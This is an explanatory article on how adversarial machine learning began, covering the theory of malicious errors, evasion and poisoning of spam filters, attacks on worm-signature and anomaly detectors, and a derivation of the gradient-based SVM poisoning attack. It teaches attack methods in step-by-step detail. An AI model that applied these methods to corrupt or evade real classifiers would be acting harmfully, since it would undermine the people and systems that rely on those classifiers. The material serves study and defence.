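# How adversarial machine learning began, from poisoned support vector machines to adversarial examples for deep networks

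## Support vector machines, neural networks and the two ways to attack a classifier

Adversarial machine learning studies how someone can deliberately make a learned classifier fail, and how to build classifiers that resist such attacks. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks Against Support Vector Machines*, planted a single example in the training data of a handwriting classifier and, in their example runs, raised its error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, changed photographs so slightly that a person could hardly see the difference, and a deep neural network that had recognised the originals labelled the altered copies as ostriches.

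Biggio, Nelson and Laskov corrupted the data from which a classifier learned, while Szegedy and colleagues altered the images given to an already trained classifier. Both groups used gradients to choose their changes, and much of the background needed to understand their work is knowing which quantity's gradient they took, and with respect to what.

### Classifiers, scores and losses

A classifier is a function that takes a vector x of numbers, called features, and returns a label from a fixed list. For an image, the features are usually pixel brightness values, and for a spam filter they might record which words an email contains. With two classes, researchers usually write the labels as +1 and −1, and in security work +1 tends to stand for the malicious class.

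Most classifiers first compute a continuous score g(x), the discriminant function, and then threshold it. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, presented in 2013 and posted online in 2017) sets the label to −1 if g(x) < 0 and +1 otherwise. The score is more useful to an attacker than the label because it usually shifts a little with every small change in x, while the label changes only at the boundary between the classes, so an attacker can't use it to tell where that boundary lies. The gradient ∇g, which consists of the slopes of g along each feature, points in the direction in which the score rises fastest, and a small step the opposite way lowers the score fastest.

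Training a classifier means choosing its parameters, the numbers that can be adjusted, to make a loss small. The loss is a number that grows as the classifier's answers get worse. Practitioners add it up over a training set of labelled examples, usually with an extra term that penalises complicated solutions, and use an optimiser to search for good parameters. They hold back a validation set for comparing settings, and a test set that they use only at the end to estimate the error rate on new inputs. In the 2012 poisoning paper by Biggio and colleagues, the attacker also draws a validation set and uses it to measure how much damage a planted point does.

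These estimates assume that the training data and the inputs the classifier receives later come from the same probability distribution. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) calls this assumption stationarity. If it holds, a test error of 2% is a fair estimate of how often the classifier will fail on inputs that arrive by chance, but not on inputs that somebody picked because the classifier fails on them. A spammer who finds that the word "cheap" counts against a message and writes "che4p" instead has changed the distribution, so the measured error rate no longer applies.

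### The support vector machine

In its simplest form, a support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with a flat surface, called a hyperplane. Its score is g(x) = w·x + b, where the vector w holds one weight per feature and sets the tilt of the hyperplane, and b shifts it. Many hyperplanes may separate the same training data. The SVM uses the one with the largest margin, the distance from the hyperplane to the nearest training point. If w and b are scaled so that the nearest points score exactly +1 or −1, the margin equals 1/‖w‖, so a wider margin means a shorter w.

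Real data rarely separate cleanly, and the soft-margin SVM therefore lets training points violate the margin at a price. It chooses w and b to minimise

½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ g(xᵢ)).

The quantity inside the sum is the hinge loss of training point i, which has features xᵢ and label yᵢ. The product yᵢ g(xᵢ) is positive when the SVM gets the label right. If the product is 2, the loss is zero. If it is 0.4, the point is on the correct side but too close to the boundary, and the loss is 0.6. If it is −1, the point is on the wrong side and the loss is 2. The constant C determines how much these losses count relative to the width of the margin. A large C makes the SVM fit individual points more closely, while a small C allows more violations in exchange for a wider margin.

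The same problem has an equivalent form, the dual, with one variable αᵢ for each training point where the original had one weight for each feature. Each αᵢ must lie between 0 and C, the sum Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ must be zero, and the weights come back through w = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ xᵢ. One can read αᵢ as the strength with which point i pulls on the boundary. At the solution, the dual variables sort the training points into three groups, here with the names from the 2012 poisoning paper:

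| Group | Dual variable | Position of the point |
|---|---|---|
| Margin support vectors | 0 < αᵢ < C | exactly on the margin: yᵢ g(xᵢ) = 1 |
| Error support vectors | αᵢ = C | inside the margin or on the wrong side: yᵢ g(xᵢ) < 1 |
| Reserve points | αᵢ = 0 | safely beyond the margin: yᵢ g(xᵢ) > 1 |

"Error support vector" is a slightly misleading name, since a point between the hyperplane and the margin can have αᵢ = C and still be classified correctly. Deleting a reserve point would leave the boundary where it was, so a planted point that becomes one does nothing for a poisoner. The cap C offers limited protection against poisoning because it limits αᵢ, but w depends on the product αᵢ xᵢ, and nothing in the training problem limits xᵢ. In the linear case, Biggio and colleagues had to bound the attack point themselves.

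The boundary so far is flat, but kernels let it curve. In the dual, training points enter only through their inner products xᵢ·xⱼ. One can replace each of these with a kernel k(xᵢ, xⱼ), a function that equals an inner product in some richer feature space, without computing coordinates in that space. The score becomes g(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ k(x, xᵢ) + b. A common choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²), which equals 1 when two points coincide and decays towards 0 as they move apart, faster for larger γ. An RBF score is in effect a weighted vote in which nearby training points count most. The RBF kernel is smooth, so an attacker can still differentiate the score.

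### Neural networks and their gradients

A three-layer neural network computes φ(x) = φ₃(φ₂(φ₁(x; W₁); W₂); W₃), where each layer transforms the output of the previous layer using its own weights W. A typical layer forms weighted sums of its inputs and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. In a classifier, the last layer usually applies a softmax, which turns the final scores into one probability per class. A network is called "deep" if it has several layers. AlexNet, the network that misclassified altered images as ostriches, has eight layers with weights. Five are convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, and the other three connect every unit to every unit of the previous layer.

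Since the network is a composition of functions with known slopes, the chain rule gives the slope of the loss with respect to any weight or input pixel. Backpropagation is the standard procedure for computing these slopes, working from the output back towards the input. Someone training a network holds the images fixed and uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights to adjust them so that the loss falls. An attacker can apply the same procedure to the finished network, keeping the weights fixed and using the gradient with respect to the pixels to change the image so that the loss rises on the correct label or falls on a chosen wrong one.

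The linear score g(x) = w·x is a simple example of the contrast. Its gradient with respect to w is x, and its gradient with respect to x is w. If w = (2, −1) and x = (1, 3), the score is −1. An attacker who adds 0.3w to x gets (1.6, 2.7), which has a score of 0.5, so the label flips without any change to the classifier.

Szegedy and colleagues used the gradient with respect to the input in an optimiser called L-BFGS, which searches for a small change that produces a chosen wrong label. Poisoning requires a more complicated derivative, that of the validation loss with respect to the planted training point. The planted point affects this loss only through retraining: moving it changes the αᵢ and b, which change the score of every validation example. The 2012 paper's main technical step was to work out this derivative for an SVM.

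### MNIST and ImageNet

Both papers ran experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each image is a greyscale square of 28 by 28 pixels, giving 784 features, and researchers commonly divide the pixel values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. The standard training set has 60,000 images. Biggio and colleagues set up two-digit problems (7 against 1, 9 against 8, 4 against 0) and trained on only 100 images at a time, with 500 more for validation. The jump in error they reported from one planted point therefore came from altering about 1% of the training data. Szegedy and colleagues used all ten digits and the full training set. MNIST is small and old, but anyone can look at an attacked digit and judge what the attack did to it.

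Deng and colleagues introduced ImageNet, a large database of labelled photographs, in 2009. In 2012, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton built AlexNet to sort its photographs into 1,000 classes. The simplicity of digit images could not explain an attack that worked on these photographs.

### Poisoning and evasion

A poisoning attack adds or alters training data so that the model trained on it fails. An evasion attack alters an input so that an already trained model misclassifies it. Szegedy and colleagues coined the term still used for such an altered input, "adversarial example". The alteration is usually very slight.

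Older papers use different terms. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues proposed the first general classification of such attacks, calling an attack "causative" if it influences training and "exploratory" if it only exploits the finished classifier. *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field by Biggio and Roli (2017), treats these as earlier names for poisoning and evasion. That is close enough for most purposes, but "exploratory" also covered probing a classifier to extract private information without trying to cause an error.

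The usual reference for current terminology is the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), last updated in March 2025. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and by what the attacker wants. An availability attack degrades the model for everyone, an integrity attack produces particular wrong outputs that suit the attacker, and a privacy attack extracts information. In this scheme, the SVM attack of 2012 is availability poisoning, and evasion is an integrity attack. NIST also uses "poisoning" more broadly than in the 2012 sense, to include tampering directly with a model's parameters as well as with its data.

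In their taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues use "targeted" in two senses. An evasion attack is targeted when the attacker picks the wrong label that the model should output, and a poisoning attack is targeted when it aims at a few particular inputs. Szegedy's attack on AlexNet was targeted in the evasion sense, with "ostrich" as the chosen label.

### What the attacker knows

An attacker with perfect knowledge, now called a white-box attacker, knows the features, the type of model and its trained parameters. NIST's definition also includes the training data, though the 2013 evasion paper's does not. Having the data hardly matters for evasion, since anyone who has the function g can compute its gradient without them, but it matters a great deal for poisoning, because the attacker has to predict how retraining will change the model. In the 2012 paper, Biggio and colleagues assume that the attacker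 has the training set. They concede that this is generally unrealistic and suggest that a real attacker could use another set from the same distribution.

It makes sense to assume that the attacker knows this much, partly because doing so gives a worst case and partly because secrecy is a poor defence. The 2014 chapter by Biggio and colleagues recommends assuming that the attacker knows at least the learning algorithm and the features.

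In the 2013 evasion paper, an attacker with limited knowledge knows the features and the type of classifier but has neither the trained model nor its training data. The attacker can instead collect data from a similar source, get labels from the target if it accepts queries, and train a surrogate model on the result. The attacker then computes the attack on the surrogate. If the altered input also fools the target, the attack transfers. NIST calls this setting "gray-box" and reserves "black-box" for attackers with minimal or no knowledge, who may only be able to submit queries. Biggio and Roli reasonably doubt that anyone ever attacks with zero knowledge, since anyone trying to fool an image classifier already knows that the features are pixels and roughly what the training images show.

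### A short chronology

- **1988:** Kearns and Li analyse learning from examples that an adversary has corrupted. Vassilev and colleagues list this as an early case of evasion, although corrupted training data is poisoning by their own definition.
- **2004:** Dalvi and colleagues show how to evade linear spam filters. Lowd and Meek follow soon after.
- **2006:** Barreno and colleagues publish their classification of attacks. Perdisci and colleagues poison a system that generates signatures for computer worms.
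- **2008:** Nelson and colleagues poison a spam filter.
- **2012:** Biggio, Nelson and Laskov present the SVM poisoning attack at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).
- **September 2013:** Biggio, Corona and colleagues present gradient-based evasion of SVMs and neural networks at the European machine learning conference ECML-PKDD.
- **21 December 2013:** Szegedy and colleagues post their paper on the preprint server arXiv. They revise it three times by 19 February 2014 and present it in April at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

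Citations often mix up the later entries. "Biggio 2013" refers to the evasion paper, but the label is often used for the SVM poisoning attack, which is a year older. The Szegedy paper is dated 2013 by its preprint or 2014 by its conference, and the choice can exaggerate the gap between it and the evasion paper. Slides from PRALab, Biggio's laboratory at the University of Cagliari, place its evasion attack "one year before adversarial examples", although the Szegedy preprint appeared about three months after the evasion paper's conference talk. Others date the start of the whole field to 2014. Biggio and Roli called that a misconception in 2017, and Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues were still correcting it in May 2026 in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a survey of twenty years of the field.

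## Attacks on learning systems before 2012

By 2012, researchers had spent most of a decade disguising spam and corrupting the training data of spam filters and intrusion detectors. The theory of learning from corrupted data was even older.

### How much bad data any learner can tolerate

In 1984 Leslie Valiant introduced what became the standard theoretical model of learning from examples, and a year later he added an adversary to it. With probability 1 − η, each example that reaches the learner is genuine. With probability η, an adversary supplies any example at all. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the correct classification rule, the distribution of the data and the internal state of the learner. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, which they first presented in 1988, asked how large η can be if the learner is to keep its error below ε.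 They proved that for nearly any class of rules it must satisfy

η < ε / (1 + ε),

however much data and computing time the learner has. For an error of 10%, the limit is 0.1/1.1, or about 9.1%. Roughly speaking, the share of bad examples has to be smaller than the error one is willing to accept.

The proof uses three inputs, u, v and w, to set up two cases that the learner can't tell apart. Under rule 1, u and v are positive and w is negative, while under rule 2, w and v are positive and u is negative. Genuine positive examples are v 90% of the time, and the other 10% are u if rule 1 is correct or w if rule 2 is correct. The adversary replaces one positive example in eleven with the input that the correct rule classifies as negative, which is w in the first case and u in the second. In both cases the learner then sees, on average, nine copies of v, one of u and one of w in every eleven supposedly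 positive examples. More data won't help, and a learner that chooses the wrong rule misclassifies 10% of the genuine positives. The adversary corrupts the negative examples in the same way.

Malicious errors are much harder to tolerate than random ones. If labels flip at random, learners can cope with error rates close to one half for many classes of rules. Learners that see only positive examples tolerate far fewer malicious errors than the formula above suggests. For a rule of the form "all of these features must be present", with n yes-or-no features, Kearns and Li lowered the limit to ε/(n − 1). With 101 features and a permitted error of 10%, the limit is one bad example in a thousand.

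The general limit applies to learners that always give the same answer to the same input, and it implies that their error can't be lower than about η/(1 − η). In *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, Blanc (2026) constructed a learner that halves this error by giving randomised answers, settling a question that had been open since 1999. In the example above, a learner could flip a coin whenever it receives u or w, and would then be wrong on 5% of the positives whichever rule is correct. Blanc also showed that learners with fixed answers do worse only because of inputs that recur often in the data, as u and w do here.

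These results all concern the best possible learner with plenty of data, and a practical algorithm can do far worse. At η = 1%, the best achievable error with fixed answers is about 1%. The single digit that Biggio, Nelson and Laskov planted in 2012 was also about 1% of a very small training set, and it raised their SVM's error by ten percentage points or more. An attacker also can't use the theory to work out which examples to plant against a given algorithm. Researchers worked that out case by case, starting with spam filters.

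### Good words

Most statistical spam filters of the early 2000s used naive Bayes. A naive Bayes filter counts how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, uses the logarithm of the ratio of the two frequencies as the word's weight, and scores a new message by adding up the weights of its words. It is therefore a linear classifier, although its weights come from word counts rather than from a search for a wide margin.

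Biggio and Roli give an example of how a spammer can evade a filter. A message contains "start", which has a weight of +2, and "bang", "portfolio", "winner" and "year", which have +1 each. Its score of 6 is above the threshold of 0, so the filter blocks it. The spammer adds "university", which has a weight of −3, and "campus", which has −4. The score falls to −1, and the message gets through with its sales pitch unchanged. Finding out which words have negative weights is the hard part for the spammer, because the weights depend on the mail that the filter learned from.

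Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, describes two attempts, from a talk at the 2004 MIT Spam Conference, to find words that would get spam past POPFile, a filter from Graham-Cumming's own project. The first added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. The second used feedback. Each message contained a web bug, a remote image that lets the sender detect when someone opens the message, and Graham-Cumming trained a second Bayesian filter on which random words had been in the messages that got through. After 10,000 messages to a single user, this produced a small set of words that reliably got spam through, including "Berkshire" and "Marriott". A contributor to *spam classification breaker*, a discussion on a Python mailing list, guessed that Graham-Cumming had once attended a conference in Berkshire and stayed at the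 Marriott. Such words would be useless against anyone else's filter, and blocking remote images stops the attack.

Adding common English words to spam worked better than adding random ones, at least against some filters. In the same year Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, trained two filters, SpamBayes and CRM114, on 6,000 messages and sent each 1,000 variants of one spam message. With 100 common words added, SpamBayes passed 943 of the variants as legitimate and marked the other 57 "unsure". With 100 words drawn at random from a dictionary, it passed none. CRM114 caught every variant in both tests. Graham-Cumming later summarised the result as showing that 50 common words suffice against SpamBayes, but this overstates the attack's success, since at 50 words the filter marked 984 of the variants "unsure" and passed none as legitimate. Critics objected that the test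 messages had very little header information, which filters normally rely on.

### Filter and spammer as opponents in a game

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, turned the contest between spammers and filters into a mathematical problem, and Biggio and Roli date the field from their work. In their model, every change to a message costs the spammer something, and every spam message that gets through earns a fixed amount. The spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that brings the filter's score below the threshold, and leaves the message alone if those changes would cost more than it would earn. Each change has a known effect on a naive Bayes filter's score, so this is a knapsack problem, which involves choosing items that reach a given total at the lowest cost. An exact solution can take very long to find, but rounding the scores makes an approximate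 one quick to compute.

The filter then makes a move of its own. When a message x′ arrives, it works out which original messages a spammer following this strategy would have turned into x′, and adds up their probabilities:

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over all x with A(x) = x′,

where A(x) is the spammer's best alteration of x (or x itself, if altering it is pointless or too expensive). The filter uses this sum in place of the ordinary probability of seeing x′ as spam. A message with suspiciously well-chosen padding thus inherits the probabilities of the unpadded spam it may have come from.

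Dalvi and colleagues tested both moves on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages. When the spammer could add up to 20 words to each, it missed all 481. The adjusted filter missed 93, and it also stopped blocking the two legitimate messages that the ordinary filter had wrongly blocked. This makes sense because a spammer who alters almost every message rarely sends plain spam, so a legitimate message that looks like plain spam becomes less suspicious. When the spammer could only swap words for synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 spam messages and the adjusted filter missed 164.

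This recovery rests on strong assumptions. Each side knows the other's costs exactly, the spammer plans against the ordinary filter without expecting the adjusted one, and nobody has tampered with the training data. Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for several rounds, and in the version with added words, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. Words that the spammer used for padding became signs of spam, so the spammer dropped them, and they became innocent again.

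### Learning a filter's weak points by asking it

A spammer rarely knows a filter's weights. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) called it unrealistic to assume that an attacker has perfect knowledge of the filter, and instead let the attacker learn about it through queries. The attacker can send test messages to an account behind the filter and see which ones it blocks. The goal is to find a message that gets through and differs as little as possible from the ideal spam message, which doesn't require reconstructing the whole filter.

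If the features are continuous quantities, the attack is simple:

1. Start with one blocked and one accepted input, and change the features of the first to those of the second one at a time. At some point the label flips, and the feature changed last must have a nonzero weight.
2. Adjust that feature by binary search until the input lies almost exactly on the boundary.
3. Move a fixed distance away from the boundary, and measure how far each of the other features has to move before the label flips again. A feature with a large weight needs only a small move, so these distances give all the weights relative to the first.
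4. Go back to the ideal input and change only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost.

Lowd and Meek proved that this attack comes within any desired factor of the lowest possible cost, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Words in an email are harder to handle because they are either present or absent, so the attacker can't adjust them gradually. Even deciding whether a given word can affect the label is NP-complete, so no efficient method is known. The attacker can still get close to the optimum if every word change has the same cost. Starting from an accepted message, the attacker repeatedly undoes a change, or replaces two changes with one, whenever the filter still accepts the result. When no such step remains, the message has at most twice the minimum number of changes.

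Lowd and Meek trained two linear spam filters, a naive Bayes model and a maximum entropy model, on 500,000 hand-labelled Hotmail messages. The maximum entropy model fits its word weights jointly, while naive Bayes counts each word separately. With a list of 1,000 common words, the median attack changed 34 words to get past naive Bayes and 12 to get past maximum entropy. In every configuration, the median attack changed at most 17% more words than the optimum, and the worst changed 50% more. These figures exclude the 16% of naive Bayes runs and 28% of maximum entropy runs in which the attacker never found a first word that affected the filter's decision.

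The attack needed about 25,000 test messages in the median naive Bayes run with the short word list, and 261,000 with a list of 23,000 words. A spammer who accepted a cruder result needed far fewer queries, or none. In other experiments that year, Lowd and Meek got half of the blocked spam past either filter by adding 30 words if they could query it, and 150 or fewer if they couldn't. In *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) extended the theory to classifiers that divide the inputs into two sets, one of which is convex (it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points). They, too, found near-optimal evasions without reconstructing the boundary.

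Since the cheapest attack on a linear classifier goes for the features with the most weight, one obvious defence is to avoid relying on a few features. In 2006 Globerson and Roweis trained SVM-like classifiers on the assumption that an opponent would delete up to K features from every input, choosing the ones that hurt most. For a training point x with label y, they replaced the ordinary hinge loss with

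max(0, 1 − y w·x + s),

where s is the sum of the K largest contributions y wⱼ xⱼ to the correct answer. Suppose K = 1 and a spam message scores 6. If the whole score comes from one word, deleting it leaves 0. If six words contribute 1 each, the score only falls to 5, and the training procedure therefore prefers the second kind of solution. Globerson and Roweis showed that one can find the best weights by quadratic programming, the same kind of optimisation that trains an ordinary SVM, and applied the method to spam and handwritten digits. It protects against deletion only, so adding good words remains possible.

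### Poisoning spam filters

Filters have to learn from new mail to keep up with spammers, so spammers can get their own messages into the training data. In Biggio and Roli's example, suppose the filter's owner reports the padded message as spam and the filter learns from it and others like it. The weights of "university" and "campus" rise to +1. The padded message now scores 8, so the padding no longer gets it past the filter, but a student's email about the university campus gets 2 points toward spam from those two words alone.

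Stern, Mason and Shepherd showed this effect in a 2004 technical report, which Graham-Cumming summarises. They added common English words to the spam used for training and testing, and the filter's precision fell from 84% to 67% in one experiment and from 94% to 84% in another. Precision is the share of blocked messages that are spam, so a larger share of the mail the filter blocked was legitimate.

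Graham-Cumming attacked a spam filter that learned automatically from every message it received, flooding it with one-word spam messages that each contained a different random string. Each new string made the known spam words a smaller part of all spam, which lowered their weights. It took 341,700 such messages to get 101 of 3,417 real spam messages through, and the share of spam caught fell from 99.8% to just under 97%. The attacker had sent about 97% of the mail in the experiment. Graham-Cumming concluded that poisoning was real but either impractical or easy to defeat.

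In 2008 Nelson and colleagues made poisoning look much more practical. They attacked the spam filter SpamBayes with messages containing an entire dictionary. The attacker chose the text but didn't need to choose the label, because the recipient or the filter would correctly label these messages as spam. After training, nearly every English word counted against a message. An attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the filter unusable, because it let too little legitimate mail through. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (Miller, Xiang and Kesidis, 2019) describes another way to get messages labeled as spam, which is to send legitimate-looking mail from a blacklisted address.

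Nelson and colleagues also devised a focused attack to block a single expected email, such as a competitor's bid. An attacker who could guess much of the email's wording sent spam containing the same words, and a well-informed attacker kept the email out of the victim's inbox 90% of the time. As a defence, they proposed testing how each new message affected the filter's accuracy and excluding from training any message that reduced it. This worked well against the dictionary attack, whose messages noticeably reduced accuracy.

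In *interesting paper*, a message to the SpamBayes mailing list, Mason (2008) wrote that the attack was very similar to the one in the 2004 report, which he had co-written, and that he had not seen spammers use it. His objection about novelty is fair for the basic idea, but the 2004 report had not shown that 1% of the training data was enough for the attack to work.

### Poisoning intrusion detectors

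A computer worm spreads copies of itself, and automatic systems of the mid-2000s collected these copies and learned a signature from them, often a list of byte sequences that they all shared. Newsome, Karp and Song pointed out in *Paragraph* (2006) that the worm's author controls all these samples. Improbable's *Dropped red herring attacks* (2014) credits them with first describing one of their attacks, the Dropped Red Herring. The attacker puts a set of irrelevant features into every early copy of the worm, and the learner includes them all in the signature. The attacker then leaves one feature out, so new copies no longer match and spread freely until the system has collected enough of them to learn a new signature. Then the attacker drops another feature. Ten irrelevant features can give the worm ten such periods. Checking the training labels wouldn't help, because they are all correct.

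Anomaly detectors learn what normal traffic looks like, without needing samples of attacks, and raise an alarm when something deviates from it. In 2009, Rubinstein, Nelson, Huang and several colleagues poisoned a detector that monitored a backbone network using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions in which traffic varies most. The detector treated variation along these directions as normal and raised an alarm when too much traffic fell outside them. An attacker planning to flood part of the network could first send irregular bursts of junk traffic along the same route. This increased the variation there, so the retrained detector treated that direction as normal and was less likely to raise an alarm during the later flood. The attacker needed to control only some of the traffic entering the network, and moderate amounts of junk substantially improved the chance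 of evading detection. A slower version of the attack increased the junk a little with each retraining, so that no single week's traffic looked unusual.

In 2010 Kloft and Laskov studied a detector simple enough to analyse exactly. It keeps an average of past traffic, the centroid, and raises an alarm for any point outside a sphere centred on it. The attacker wants to move the centroid towards a planned attack until the attack lies inside the sphere, but can only use points that the detector accepts. The best choice at every step is a point at the edge of the sphere, in the direction of the planned attack.

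How fast this works depends on the detector's memory. If every new point moves c by 1/n of the distance to it, each planted point shifts c by r/n, and n of them shift it by a full radius. If the detector instead starts with n points and averages everything it has accepted, each planted point shifts c less than the one before. After i planted points the shift is about r ln(1 + i/n), so moving c by three radii takes about 19n points. Barreno and colleagues had already derived a lower bound on the attacker's effort for a detector of this kind in 2006.

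So far the attacker has supplied all the new traffic. If the attacker supplies only a share ν, genuine traffic pulls c back. At a displacement D, the average push is proportional to νr and the average pull to (1 − ν)D, and the two balance at

D = r ν/(1 − ν).

An attacker who controls 10% of the traffic can hold the center c about 0.11r from its proper place, and must control half of all traffic to move it by the full radius r. An attacker with a small share can therefore hide only attacks that already looked nearly normal. The displacement, as a fraction of r, follows the same formula as the lowest achievable error in the theory of malicious errors, η/(1 − η). Kloft and Laskov found that their bounds closely matched experiments with real web traffic.

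### The 2006 taxonomy and what the attacks had in common

Barreno and colleagues drew up their classification when most of these poisoning attacks were still to come. Besides separating causative from exploratory attacks, they asked what kind of harm an attack does and how specific it is. The harm is to integrity or availability, much as in the NIST taxonomy, though blocking a single legitimate email counts here as an availability attack too. A targeted attack concerns particular inputs, and an indiscriminate one will settle for any error of the right kind. The attacks above fit into this scheme as follows:

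| Attack | Influence | Harm | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding spam with good words | Exploratory | Integrity | Either |
| Dictionary attack on SpamBayes | Causative | Availability | Indiscriminate |
| Focused attack on SpamBayes | Causative | Availability | Targeted |
| Dropped Red Herring | Causative | Integrity | Targeted |
| Junk traffic against the PCA detector | Causative | Integrity | Targeted |
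| Dragging the centroid | Causative | Integrity | Targeted |

The distinctions matter for defence. Graham-Cumming recommended withholding all feedback from senders. This stops a spammer from finding good words by trial and error, but it does not stop a dictionary attack, which needs no feedback.

The targets were all simple models: a weighted sum of words, a list of byte sequences, a handful of directions, a sphere. Researchers mostly devised each attack by hand, by studying how the model worked and finding a part that an outsider could influence. Dalvi and colleagues, Lowd and Meek, and Kloft and Laskov did derive optimal or near-optimal attacks, but their derivations relied on the particular form of the model. Poisoning a naive Bayes filter is easy to plan because the filter only counts words, so an attacker can calculate how one more message will change the counts. Poisoning an SVM is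 harder to plan because one new training point can change how much the other points influence the boundary.

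## How one planted training point can corrupt a support vector machine

Four points on a line are enough to show how a planted point affects an SVM. Suppose the clean training set has two negative points, at −2 and −1, and two positive points, at 1 and 2. With a single feature, the score is g(x) = wx + b, and training with C = 1 gives w = 1 and b = 0. The boundary is at 0, halfway between the classes, and the points at −1 and 1 are on the margin.

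An attacker now adds a fifth point at 2 and labels it negative. If the SVM kept its old parameters, the planted point would have a hinge loss of 3, and the training objective, including ½w², would be 3.5. Retraining lowers the objective to about 2.89 with w = 2/3 and b = −1/3, which moves the boundary to 0.5. The four clean points stay on the correct side, but the SVM would misclassify a new positive example at 0.3.

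Planting the point at 4 does far more damage. The old parameters now give an objective value of 5.5, and w = 2/3 with b = −1/3 gives 4.22. The minimum is 4, at w = 0 and b = −1. The score is then −1 everywhere, so the SVM classifies every input as negative. Each genuine positive has a loss of 2, but the planted point would otherwise raise the objective even more.

| Planted negative | w | b | Boundary | Clean points misclassified |
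|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 4 |
| At 2 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 0.5 | 0 of 4 |
| At 4 | 0 | −1 | None | 2 of 4 |

When the data has one feature, an attacker can try a few positions for the planted point and find a harmful one. An image of a digit has 784 features, too many for trial and error to work well. In 2012, Biggio and colleagues worked out which way to move the point to increase the damage fastest.

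### The attacker's problem

The attacker chooses the label y_c of the planted point in advance and then looks for the best features x_c. To measure the damage, the attacker draws a validation set and adds up the hinge losses on it:

maximise L(x_c) = Σᵥ max(0, 1 − yᵥ g(xᵥ)),

where g is the score of the SVM that results from training on the clean data plus the planted point (x_c, y_c).

The condition on g is itself an optimisation problem, because training an SVM means minimising its cost. Every candidate x_c leads to a different trained SVM, and only that SVM determines L. Researchers call this a bilevel problem, with the attacker's maximisation as the upper level and the learner's minimisation as the lower level.

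The attacker uses the hinge loss rather than the number of errors, which changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient. The validation set has to be separate from the training data because the aim is to make the SVM fail on new inputs, not just on the examples it learned from.

### Differentiating through the retraining

For any point i, let mᵢ = yᵢ g(xᵢ) − 1 be the amount by which it clears the margin. Let Q_ij = yᵢ yⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ), the kernel value of two points multiplied by both labels. Then

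mᵢ = Σⱼ Q_ij αⱼ + yᵢ b − 1,

where j runs over all training points, including the planted point c. A validation point v adds −mᵥ to the attacker's objective if mᵥ is negative, and nothing otherwise. The attacker therefore needs to know how mᵥ responds when x_c moves. Below, ∂ stands for the rate of change as one feature of x_c increases and the SVM adapts to the new position.

**Step 1: the validation points.** Moving the planted point changes its kernel value with v, and it also changes the dual variables and b. By the product rule,

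∂mᵥ = α_c ∂Q_vc + Σⱼ Q_vj ∂αⱼ + yᵥ ∂b.

The sum now includes only the margin support vectors, a set called S. Reserve points stay at α = 0 and error support vectors stay at α = C, so their dual variables don't change when the planted point moves slightly. The formula also treats α_c as constant. This is exact only if the planted point is itself an error support vector, with α_c = C, as a badly mislabelled point normally is.

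**Step 2: the training points.** The unknown quantities are the ∂αⱼ and ∂b. They follow from the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which any optimal solution of the training problem must satisfy. Two of these conditions matter here. Each margin support vector has mᵢ = 0, and the αⱼ yⱼ of all training points add up to zero. Both must remain true after the move, so their derivatives are zero:

Σⱼ Q_ij ∂αⱼ + yᵢ ∂b = −α_c ∂Q_ic for every i in S,

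Σⱼ yⱼ ∂αⱼ = 0,

with both sums over S.

**Step 3: the linear system.** If S contains s points, these are s + 1 linear equations in s + 1 unknowns. Let Q_SS be the matrix of the Q_ij within S, let ∂Q_Sc be the column of the ∂Q_ic, and define r = Q_SS⁻¹ y_S and ζ = y_S · r. The solution is

∂α = −α_c (Q_SS⁻¹ − r rᵀ/ζ) ∂Q_Sc,

∂b = −(α_c/ζ) r · ∂Q_Sc.

The inverse matrix is the same whichever feature moves, so the attacker computes it once and uses it for all 784.

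**Step 4: substitution.** Putting these into the formula for ∂mᵥ gives

∂L = −α_c Σᵥ (∂Q_vc + Mᵥ ∂Q_Sc), summed over validation points with mᵥ < 0,

where Mᵥ = −[Q_vS (Q_SS⁻¹ − r rᵀ/ζ) + yᵥ rᵀ/ζ]. The term ∂Q_vc is the direct effect of moving the planted point, and the term with Mᵥ is the effect of the other points readjusting. Biggio and colleagues printed this formula without the leading minus sign, both in 2012 and in their 2014 chapter. Anyone who follows the printed version literally will move the point in the direction that reduces the loss.

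The four-point example is a good check on the derivation. With the planted point at 2, the margin support vectors are the clean points at −1 and 2. Q_SS has no inverse here, but the equations of step 2 can still be solved directly. Moving the planted point right by a small distance δ lowers w by δ. The dual variables of the two margin support vectors each rise by δ/3, which raises w by δ/3 through the point at −1 and by 2δ/3 through the point at 2. These effects cancel, and b doesn't change either, so the gradient is zero. A planted negative anywhere between 1/3 and 10/3 produces the same classifier.

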